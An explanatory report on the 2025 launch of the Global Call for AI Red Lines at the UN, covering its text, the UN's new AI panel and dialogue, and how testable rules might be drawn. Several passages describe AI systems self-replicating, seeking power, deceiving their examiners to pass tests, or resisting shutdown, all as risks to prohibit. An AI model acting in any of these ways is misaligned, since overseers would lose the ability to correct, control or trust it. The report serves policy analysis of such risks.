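# The Launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the 2025 UN General Assembly

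## The call, the UN week and the bodies involved

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a signed statement urging governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on which AI behaviors and uses to prohibit. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, announced it on the morning of Monday 22 September 2025. She spoke in the General Assembly Hall in New York at a meeting marking the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The organizers published the text the same day with more than 200 prominent signatories.

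### What a red line is

The campaign uses "red line" to mean a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI judged too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. This makes a red line unconditional, unlike most rules about AI, which might let a company sell a system if, for example, it has tested the system, disclosed certain information or kept a person in charge.

The website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines sorts its examples into two kinds. A use red line limits what people may do with AI. The standard example is mass surveillance, where the rule would forbid police to follow every face through a city, even if they own software that can do it. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system itself may do, even when told to. The usual example is a system that copies itself onto other computers without authorization. Forbidding users to order this would not be enough, since it might happen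 without any user asking, so the developer must build a system that will not do it.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, compares behaviour red lines to the rules against meltdowns at nuclear plants, where the operator has to show in advance that the plant is safe. Punishment afterwards would not undo an irreversible loss of control. The post acknowledges that developers of many systems built on large language models probably could not supply such proof, because nobody can trace well enough why the models produce what they produce, and because people keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards.

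Use red lines and behaviour red lines can overlap. Surveillance appears under both headings in the post, where a use red line stops an authority from watching public spaces and a behaviour red line requires an AI agent to refuse to track its owner's neighbours, even if the owner only wants a safer house. Some behaviours are also much easier to define than others. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a tester can check for it. "Power-seeking" is harder to define because a system that gathers computing power for a harmless task might look much like one that gathers it for a harmful one. The post proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

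News coverage did not always keep the distinction. *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN*, a report on the launch in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, mentions only bans on "uses" in its definition.

### The organizers

Three organizations ran the launch with 20 partners. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, advises on policy and does technical research on major AI risks. The Future Society, a non-profit founded in 2014, advises policymakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, researches how to build systems that provably follow human preferences. The lead organizers were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, and Niki Iliadis, who directs The Future Society's work on global AI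 governance.

None of the three is a government or a UN body. Only member states can put a draft resolution to a vote in the General Assembly, so the campaign could publish, brief and persuade, but it needed a member state's delegation to put one forward.

### Who may speak in the high-level week, and what they can decide

Each September, heads of state, heads of government and ministers come to New York for the Assembly's high-level week, which in 2025 ran from 22 to 30 September. During that week, "the UN" refers to many separate meetings, often in the same building, with very different powers.

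| Meeting | Who may speak | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 80th-anniversary meeting | The Assembly's President, the Secretary-General and invited guests | Nothing; it was a ceremony |
| General debate | Each member state in turn, usually through its president, prime minister or a minister | Nothing; each statement puts a government's position on record |
| Security Council debate | The Council's 15 members, plus other states and experts it invites | Nothing by debate alone; the Council can separately adopt resolutions, some of them binding on all member states |
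| Side event | Anyone the hosts invite | Nothing |

Ressa spoke at the first of these. The programme, in the United Nations' *High-level Plenary Meeting of the General Assembly to commemorate the 80th anniversary* (2025), allots one hour to a youth chorus, a video, two speeches by UN leaders, a poem and "reflections" from three speakers. The other two were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway. The programme included no national statements and no text to adopt. Ressa could address the right audience from the Assembly's podium, but she spoke for no government, and nobody present had to respond. The UN's news story about the morning, *UN marks 80th anniversary of its founding* (2025), quotes the two UN leaders but does not mention the call.

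The general debate began the next day. National leaders give prepared speeches one after another instead of debating each other. If a president had endorsed the call there, the endorsement would have carried more weight than any laureate's because it would have been a government's official position, but it would not have been a decision by the Assembly.

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose obligations on unwilling states, because member states agree under the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios used the Council's 24 September debate on AI to reject "centralized control and global governance"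 of the technology. A binding Council resolution on red lines was therefore unrealistic, since the United States could veto it.

Most of the week's events are side events. Governments, charities and companies host them, choose the speakers and write the agenda. The organizers planned to present the call at a side event called AI Safety Connect on 25 September. The venue was UN headquarters, according to the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). Holding a side event there is convenient and adds some prestige, but it doesn't give the event UN authority.

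### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The same Thursday, the UN launched its own forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. It is paired with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A UN advisory group recommended similar bodies in September 2024, and governments committed to creating the two that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and the Assembly approved the outcome by consensus on 26 August 2025, four weeks before Ressa's speech.

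The outcome was the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325. It is four pages long, and the limits of both bodies are easy to find.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. Their main task is an annual report that reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Assembly required the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is a problem for supporters of red lines because a red line is a prescription. The Panel can report evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves and what might follow if they did, but recommending that governments ban self-copying would go beyond its mandate. The campaign's list of next steps includes a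 Panel brief setting out scientific consensus on clear and verifiable red lines, which would be at the limit of what the Panel may do.

Journalists and experts often compare the Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC's assessments take six or seven years, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers. The AI panel reports every year, and its founding resolution includes no step for governments to approve its findings. This makes the Panel faster and more independent, but it also means that no government has endorsed its conclusions. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on fuller operating principles and settled for a vague text.

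Ressa later became co-chair of the Panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the call. Both serve as individuals, so their roles do not make the call UN policy. The Panel also works by consensus, which has a moderating effect. In June 2026, Ressa told the Assembly that the coming preliminary report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

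The Dialogue is the political half of the arrangement. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and the gap in computing power between rich and poor countries. Each meeting results in a summary drafted by the two co-chairs, which states do not vote on and do not have to accept.

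Only the second Dialogue could produce a stronger outcome. Under the resolution, its co-chairs are to consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities. The meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Panel's first full annual report is also due in 2027. Both come after the campaign's deadline of December 2026.

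Neither body covers military AI, because the Assembly limited both to the "non-military domain". This excludes two of the campaign's most familiar examples, AI control of nuclear launches and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

Only one of the resolution's twelve operative paragraphs directly asks states to do anything. It "encourages" them, along with companies and foundations, to help the two bodies function, including through voluntary contributions. The resolution does not require anyone to follow the Panel's findings or report back to the Dialogue, and it sets no penalty for ignoring either.

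### Are they worth having?

*Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), published by the London think tank Chatham House four days before Ressa's speech, called the new arrangements "a symbolic triumph" but "mostly powerless" in practice. It gave three reasons. Money was short, and the office supporting both bodies would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some from technology firms. The rivalry between the United States and China was getting worse. And the new bodies could help set an agenda but not enforce it.

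Yet Chatham House also thought them worth defending as the world's most inclusive forum on AI. Most countries have no vote in what the G7 or the OECD decides about AI, since the G7 has seven members and the OECD has a few dozen, mostly rich ones. The first full Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by international lawyers. Chatham House hoped such a forum would produce norms, which can influence governments without binding them.

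When every country has to accept a text, it tends to include only what nobody objects to. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) treats this difficulty as inseparable from the Dialogue's legitimacy. Wide membership is plainly an asset for sharing computing power or expertise with poorer countries. It helps less with red lines on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), because the companies that train these models are concentrated in very few countries. The United States, home to most of the leading ones, did not attend the Dialogue's launch. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, it also voted in February 2026 against appointing the Panel's members, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, and called both bodies a "significant overreach".

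### Political agreement, resolution and treaty

The call asks for an "international agreement", a phrase that could cover at least three quite different things.

A political agreement is a joint statement of what governments intend to do. Any group of governments can make one quickly, without a vote in parliament, and a government that breaks it harms only its reputation. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed such an agreement, a ministerial statement on identifying risk thresholds for frontier AI. The post on the OECD's site describes the campaign's demand as an "international political agreement".

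The General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote or by consensus, with one vote for each member state and no vetoes. A resolution can create UN bodies and give instructions to UN staff, as resolution 79/325 did, but for states it is generally a recommendation. The campaign cites as a precedent the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which called on states to prohibit human cloning but did not legally require them to do so.

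A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that join it. Governments negotiate and sign the text, then usually ratify it at home, and it takes effect once enough of them have ratified it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Treaties take time, but they can include inspections. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

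The campaign's organizers published a plan for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that opened negotiations. Binding rules would be negotiated afterwards, and the organizers did not expect a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

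## What the call asked for and how it was worded

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is 184 words long. Four of its eight sentences describe the danger, three argue for an agreement, and the last contains the request. The campaign's website adds pages of questions and answers, but the signatories signed only the short text.

### The text, clause by clause

The call opens by acknowledging that AI could do a great deal of good. It then warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and lists six risks that would grow with it: engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation (including of children), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. Some of these are much easier to ban than others. A rule can forbid a company to release a model that helps people build a pathogen, but it is hard to say what a rule against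 mass unemployment would forbid, and none of the campaign's example red lines deals with jobs. The list works better as a set of reasons to sign, since an economist worried about work and a diplomat worried about bioweapons can each find their concern in it.

According to the second paragraph, some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, and people are giving them more freedom to act anyway. Its most serious claim is that meaningful human control will become "increasingly difficult" in the coming years. The drafters attributed this claim to "many experts", which makes signing easier for someone who takes the warning seriously but doubts the forecast.

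The call does not use the word "extinction". Readers complained about this in the comments on the LessWrong launch announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. Segerie, one of the two lead organizers, replied that the drafters had hesitated and then deliberately left the word out because most of the heads of state and organizations would have refused to sign. He also argued that loss of control comes before most of the worst outcomes anyway, and said early trials with signatories had suggested that policymakers found loss of control more concrete.

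The third paragraph calls for an agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines, meaning that developers can tell in advance what is forbidden and outsiders can check whether they obeyed. Segerie said the drafters included verification and enforcement because they knew the history of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly violated. The risks must also be "universally unacceptable", which considerably narrows the range of risks covered. The campaign's website calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states, including rivals, can agree.

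The lines should also "build upon and enforce" existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments, so that every provider of advanced AI answers to "shared thresholds". Governments would have to make the voluntary commitments compulsory before anyone could enforce them. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, is milder and speaks of strengthening the frameworks and commitments ("tout en les renforçant"). It also calls for an "accord politique international", where the English has only "international agreement". A political agreement creates no legal duties, so the French request is more modest on this point.

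According to the last sentence, governments should reach the agreement by the end of 2026, "ensuring" that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Read alone, this could mean that enforcement should already be working by then. But the organizers' own plan was for binding negotiations to start only around that time, which fits a looser reading in which the agreement merely provides for enforcement. They chose 2026 because of the pace of the technology. The website cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which the median expert forecast for AI that can copy itself and spread across the internet unaided was 2027.

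### The example lines and the three pillars

The signed text does not include any specific red lines. The organizers list examples on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, but they write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" will have to define them. The list had eight entries in autumn 2025, and by mid-2026 the organizers had added two more, on children's safety and large-scale persuasion.

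| Example | What governments would prohibit | Precedent cited in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command (use) | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | An understanding between the US and China |
| Autonomous weapons (use) | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
| Mass surveillance (use) | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | A UNESCO recommendation with 193 member states behind it |
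| Impersonation (use) | Systems that let users believe they are dealing with a human | None |
| Children's safety (use) | Generating sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors | None |
| Persuasion (use) | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | None |
| Cyberattack (behaviour) | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
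| Weapons of mass destruction (behaviour) | Deploying systems that help people develop such weapons | The biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Self-replication (behaviour) | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization | Agreement among Chinese and US scientists |
| Termination (behaviour) | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them | The Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) |

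The sorting is rough. For example, help with weapons of mass destruction counts as a behaviour, even though it also requires a person who wants the weapon. Several entries also depend on words whose meaning negotiators could dispute for months, such as "critical", "meaningful" and "significantly".

The organizers tried to improve the cyber entry, which began as a single sentence about the uncontrolled release of dangerous agents. The later version sets a minimum that includes agents carrying out every stage of an attack on a well-defended target by themselves, and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws systematically faster than they are repaired. A tester could build a trial for the first, but testing the second would require tracking attackers and defenders across the whole software industry and comparing their speeds.

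The campaign wants any future treaty to include prohibitions, verification methods that auditors can use, and an independent oversight body appointed by the treaty's members. Harmonized rules would stop companies from moving to whichever country regulates least. Each government would write the rules into its own law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would develop the auditing methods and check companies in every country. The existing network of national AI safety institutes might do part of this work. The signed text covers these proposals only with the phrase "robust enforcement mechanisms", so signing it did not mean endorsing international inspectors.

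### Why the drafters left the lines out

According to Segerie, putting a specific red line into the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team was also unsure how to word the various lines, and he thought some of the wordings would have done more harm than good.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known sceptic about the abilities of large language models, signed the call despite disagreeing with its forecast and apparently with some of its account of present systems. On the day of the launch, he wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not "fully endorse the word 'soon'" and that he had a different view of what current models are doing. He still wanted governments to act, and signed because "we have let too much slide". He might well not have signed if the text had given a date for superhuman AI or defined a line by some ability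 he considers remote.

The signatories also included PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the training of more powerful models, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that Pachocki has described automated researchers, which would improve AI further, as part of OpenAI's plans. The campaign's example red line on self-improvement comes very close to that work, but it applies only without "explicit human authorization", which OpenAI would presumably give its own project. PauseAI and Pachocki probably could not have agreed on a single definition of that line.

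The call's general wording also has a drawback, because a minister can praise red lines in general without conceding anything. With a precise text, diplomats can amend each line, a government has to say which line it refuses, and a laboratory can measure whether its model has crossed one. On LessWrong, a critic asked how the call differed from any other request for regulation and predicted confusion once signatories found out they had wanted different things. Segerie answered that the call was for an international agreement by a fixed date, with prohibitions and not just tests, against risks named in the text. He granted that the critic might be right about later conflict, since the negotiations could be painful.

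Segerie is right about the date, which at least makes it possible to tell whether the campaign has succeeded. The critic has the stronger argument about the content. The text names risks, but naming a risk does not establish a rule. Two people can both fear engineered pandemics and still disagree completely about which models a company may release.

A precise red line can also be drawn in the wrong place. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that CeSIA published in November 2025, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first hesitated to release. According to the agenda, the caution was reasonable at the time, but a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

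As a middle course, the drafters could have included one red line that major powers had already accepted, most obviously human control over nuclear launches. With little political risk, this would have shown readers what a red line looks like, but it would also have drawn attention to military AI, which is outside the mandate of the UN's new Panel and Dialogue.

### What came from Beijing and Seoul

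Much of the call's vocabulary comes from two documents of 2024. In March, scientists from China and the West met for two days in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks. The organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. All five later signed the Global Call. The account says the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day and that the officials were enthusiastic.

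The scientists did what the Global Call's drafters would not do and wrote down five lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist;
- act to "unduly" increase its power and influence;
- "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
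- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Four of the five lines, all except the one on self-replication, depend on an adverb or adjective that somebody would have to turn into a number. The campaign's examples include versions of the lines on replication, weapons and cyberattacks, but not of those on power-seeking and deception. These two are arguably the hardest to test, because calling an action power-seeking requires a judgment about its purpose, and a system that deceives its examiners may pass the test.

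The Beijing statement was also blunter in other ways, with language and proposals that the Global Call's text does not contain. It referred to "catastrophic or even existential risks" and said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. It also called for governments to register the largest models and training runs, and for countries to have adequate rules of their own before gaining access to global markets.

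The call's terms "thresholds" and "voluntary corporate commitments" point to the AI summit in Seoul two months later, where 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks from its models "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate precautions. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no precautions could keep the risk below the threshold. The document also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is close to the call's "verifiable".

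The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold. The LessWrong announcement points out that nothing prevents a company from setting its threshold too high or not setting one, and that the more careful companies then fall behind. Of the 16 companies, only the Chinese developer Zhipu, since renamed Z.ai, appears among the organizations that have signed the Global Call.

In the Seoul document, the companies agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements their home governments have joined, a clause the campaign has given too little attention. If the United States and China accepted even a non-binding set of red lines, most of the leading developers would therefore already have promised to respect it.

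The two precursors set different kinds of limits. The Beijing lines are prohibitions, so a system that crosses one is unacceptable however well its developer manages it. The Seoul thresholds are conditional, so a company may build a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards are good enough. The campaign defines a red line as something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", as in Beijing, but in the call itself it asks for "shared thresholds", as in Seoul. To show that companies already apply red lines, the campaign quotes on its website an OpenAI rule on cyberattack abilities, under which the company halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Companies would find a conditional rule like this much easier to accept than a ban, and negotiators would have to decide early which of the two they were drafting.

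### From slogan to testable rule

Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council proposed three tests for a good red line six months before the launch, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, the harm should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should hold across places and times. They also wanted red lines that developers could not meet just by filtering a model's output, so that complying would require better safety engineering.

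Some of the red lines that Russell and his colleagues proposed as candidates did not pass. Whether a model's advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge, since a paragraph that is useless to a novice may give a trained chemist the missing step. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between countries, as does the list of groups that discrimination law protects. Like the campaign, they stressed that listing a red line did not mean recommending it as law.

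The post on the OECD's site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, compares two slogans from the Beijing list. One of them, "no power-seeking", is hard to test for, because even a persuasive answer to a user's question might count as gaining influence. The post suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is easier to test, because a tester can compare what the system could do before and after. But the definition would also cover an assistant that installs a useful program or asks for a password it legitimately needs. The post also suggests a list of special cases, which would avoid that problem but miss any route to power that nobody had thought to list.

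Self-replication looks easier. A tester can give a system access to a network of isolated computers, set it a task and see whether a working copy appears on a second machine. But the existing texts differ on what they forbid. The version by Russell's group forbids an AI system to copy itself autonomously, while the Beijing statement and the campaign's example forbid systems that are able to do so. A model that could copy itself but reliably refused would satisfy the first rule and break the second.

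The difference matters because the ability may already exist. In the LessWrong discussion, Segerie accepted that the paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* had shown replication to be possible in principle, though he thought 2025 systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. Another commenter objected that the line was too broad, since evolutionary algorithms, an old and harmless technique, also contain programs that copy themselves. A workable rule would probably have to specify copying onto computers outside the developer's control.

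"Improve itself" is even harder. Another commenter observed that developers already use AI to write code and evaluate new models. A human who approved each step without scrutiny would satisfy a rule about authorization without slowing anything down.

Even if negotiators settled all this, a developer would still have to show that its system complies. The post concedes that many developers probably cannot, partly because their models are so opaque. Another reason it gives is that a successful analysis would probably show that the system does cross the line, because language models learn by imitating people, and people try to preserve themselves. Ordinary testing is not enough either, because a low failure rate on typical requests means little when attackers are searching for the one prompt that works.

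According to the post, regulators should set the standard anyway. Nuclear regulators demand extremely low failure probabilities whether or not an operator knows how to achieve them, and a developer who cannot meet the standard has to design something else. This position is consistent, but it makes the demand much larger than it first appears. If developers cannot prove compliance for today's language models, a strictly enforced behaviour red line would keep many of those models off the market. The signatories who work for AI companies probably did not all understand the call that way.

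### What AI researchers made of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty of the 25 considered this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of those interviewed worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

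Most of the interviews took place before the Global Call was launched, so the study was not a poll on it. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments, which is looser than a prohibition. When relevant, they asked about the Beijing line on self-copying and self-improvement. The sample was small and not random, and ten participants were found through personal networks and recommendations, so the study is useful mainly for the arguments it records.

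The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw serious difficulties. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit described the main one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. A red line such as "no runaway self-improvement" describes what people fear, but no one can measure whether a model has crossed it. A score on a particular benchmark is measurable, but a model might pass the benchmark and be harmless, or fail it and be dangerous.

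Two company thresholds that CeSIA's agenda proposes to merge show the drift. OpenAI's applies if AI cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's applies if effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Average growth was about 35-fold a year, so the threshold is roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35) in one year. Both companies are worried about AI that speeds up its own development, but their thresholds use different multiples and different baselines, and neither threshold measures how close anyone is to losing control.

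Other objections concerned enforcement and timing. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another participant pointed out that a line drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late is worthless. A former frontier company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is easier to trust because it is hard to argue with. Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds.

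Segerie had answered a similar objection on LessWrong in the weeks after the launch. He argued that safety rules in aviation and nuclear power also rest on somewhat arbitrary numbers, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Regulators could have set the number ten times higher or lower, but he thought the important thing was to have a threshold. A treaty could state the prohibition in general terms and leave the exact test to a technical body, which would revise it as the science changed. CeSIA's agenda adds a reason not to wait for a natural boundary. CeSIA expects no sharp break between the models of 2025 and superintelligence, so people could pass the point of no return without noticing.

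The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails from tests of thousands of them, while the same agenda describes the best available risk modelling for AI as "currently bad". Nobody could yet check whether an AI system met a one-in-10,000 limit. The technical body is the better answer, since it could change the test when it no longer matched the danger. But governments would have to sign a prohibition before they knew what it covered, and some will refuse for that reason. The inspectors would also need much of the transparency that the sceptics wanted. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, where outsiders could not test them without the company's help.

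## Why the launch was timed to the high-level week

When the organizers published the call, the UN had already scheduled two official meetings on AI for the same week. Two co-founders of The Future Society, one of the three organizations behind the campaign, had also arranged a side event on AI safety at UN headquarters.

### Four days in New York

| Date | Event | The campaign's part in it |
|---|---|---|
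| Monday 22 September, 9–10 a.m. | The UN's 80th-anniversary meeting | Ressa announces the call; the organizers brief reporters the same day |
| Tuesday 23 September | The general debate opens | None |
| Wednesday 24 September, afternoon | Security Council debate on AI | None, though Yoshua Bengio, a signatory, is one of three invited briefers |
| Thursday 25 September, 3–6 p.m. | Launch of the Global Dialogue | None in the published programme |
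| Thursday 25 September | AI Safety Connect, a side event | Segerie and Iliadis discuss red lines on a panel |

Ressa spoke on Monday, the day before the general debate began, although some coverage gives the impression that she opened it. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, describes her speech as an "opening address to the General Assembly". On Tuesday morning the Assembly's President, Annalena Baerbock, told the hall that "after our intense Monday, today starts the general debate", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). As a journalist, Ressa could not have spoken in that debate, which is open only to states and a few observers, such as the European Union.

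The session had begun on 9 September, so Ressa did not open it. The organizers write on their website that they launched the call "ahead of" the session, which is slightly wrong. In their LessWrong announcement, they correctly write that the call came out at the opening of the first day of the high-level week. Anyone who thinks Ressa opened the debate will probably assume, wrongly, that governments had put the call on their agenda.

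### Stated and likely reasons

The organizers' stated reason for launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the high-level week is little more than that they wanted to reach the diplomats gathered there. On the campaign's website, they write only that the launch "seeks to encourage diplomatic action", and the press release adds nothing more specific. They explain their 2026 deadline much more fully, arguing on the website that waiting longer could leave governments less room to act, both technically and politically.

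In the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, Segerie wrote that some of his team had thought they could finish the project in 10 days after the French AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. He said he had been more realistic, but "even I was off by an order of magnitude". The launch came more than seven months after the summit, so September was probably not the original plan. The team seems to have needed the spring and summer to prepare the text and gather signatures, and then to have chosen the next event that brought enough governments together.

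Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes the statement as "timed for the UN General Assembly" but doesn't quote an organizer on why. Any further explanation of the timing is inference, though some of it is fairly safe.

Some 150 heads of state and government were in New York for the session, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), and a large press corps follows them there every year. No non-profit could gather such an audience on its own. Reporters also had a reason to write about AI that week. PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) mostly covers the Security Council debate and the new UN bodies, but gives several paragraphs to the call and to an interview with Stuart Russell. An editor might have ignored the same open letter in an ordinary week.

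The new Dialogue was probably another reason for the timing. The Assembly had agreed on the Dialogue's broad themes in August, but nobody had settled what its first full meeting, in July 2026, would do with them. The campaign hoped that the Dialogue would run a worldwide consultation on red lines and put the results in an outcome document. Asking in September gave the campaign more than nine months to persuade the people in charge.

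The high-level week also gave the campaign a podium. According to the United Nations programme, Ressa and the other two guests were to reflect on the UN's role in peace and security, sustainable development and human rights, but not AI. Ressa used part of her time to announce the campaign, which the UN could not have invited to such a ceremony nearly as easily as a Nobel Peace laureate. It is unclear whether the organizers picked the date and then found her a platform, or built the launch around an invitation she already had. In the second case, they did not really choose the date.

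AI Safety Connect's meeting on Thursday, three days after the launch, may have been more useful to the call's organizers than the launch ceremony. AI Safety Connect's founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, also co-founded The Future Society, and Miailhe had signed the call. They had held their first meeting alongside the Paris summit. Communications of the ACM reported that those opening the New York meeting included Finland's foreign minister, Singapore's digital minister and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's information technology ministry, which was organizing the next AI summit, in February. The call's organizers could talk to such officials there, after they had had time to read the text.

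### What the date cost

With 150 leaders in town, the launch had to compete with a lot of other news. At the anniversary ceremony, Baerbock spoke of the crises in Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and Haiti. That afternoon, France recognized the State of Palestine at a UN conference. On Tuesday, Donald Trump addressed the Assembly for the first time since his re-election. PBS put links to videos of Trump, Guterres and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in the middle of its story about AI.

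The launch also came too late for most of the general debate speeches. Ministries work on these for weeks, and many delegations must have had a nearly final text when Ressa spoke. In his address on Tuesday, Guterres made technology one of five themes, asked for "universal guardrails and common standards", and said that no machine should decide who lives or dies. He praised the new Panel and Dialogue but mentioned neither the call nor its deadline. He may have left the call out on purpose, but anyone who wanted it mentioned in a speech that week would have needed to show the speechwriters a draft in August.

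South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, had chosen the debate on AI as its "signature event" and sent out questions beforehand, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One question was about the most immediate risks from misuse of AI and what the Council could do about them. A delegation that liked the call could have proposed red lines in response. But Council members disagreed about whether the Council should take up AI at all, and Russia in particular worried about pre-empting talks in other UN bodies.

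Thursday's launch of the Dialogue was more tightly organized. The UN's concept note, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 19 September, three days before the call came out, for governments to join the speakers' list. Civil society groups had until 17 September to register. The UN had asked three of the opening speakers for examples of how AI could bring economic growth to the Global South, a very different subject from prohibitions.

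After the opening, each delegation had three minutes, or five if it spoke for a group of states, before the microphone cut off automatically. At the UN's recommended speed of 100 to 120 words a minute, a three-minute statement is 300 to 360 words long. Reading out the 184-word call would have taken more than half of that. The programme set aside 125 minutes for these statements, enough for about 40 speakers at most. The UN has 193 member states, and some of the slots went to companies, charities and UN agencies.

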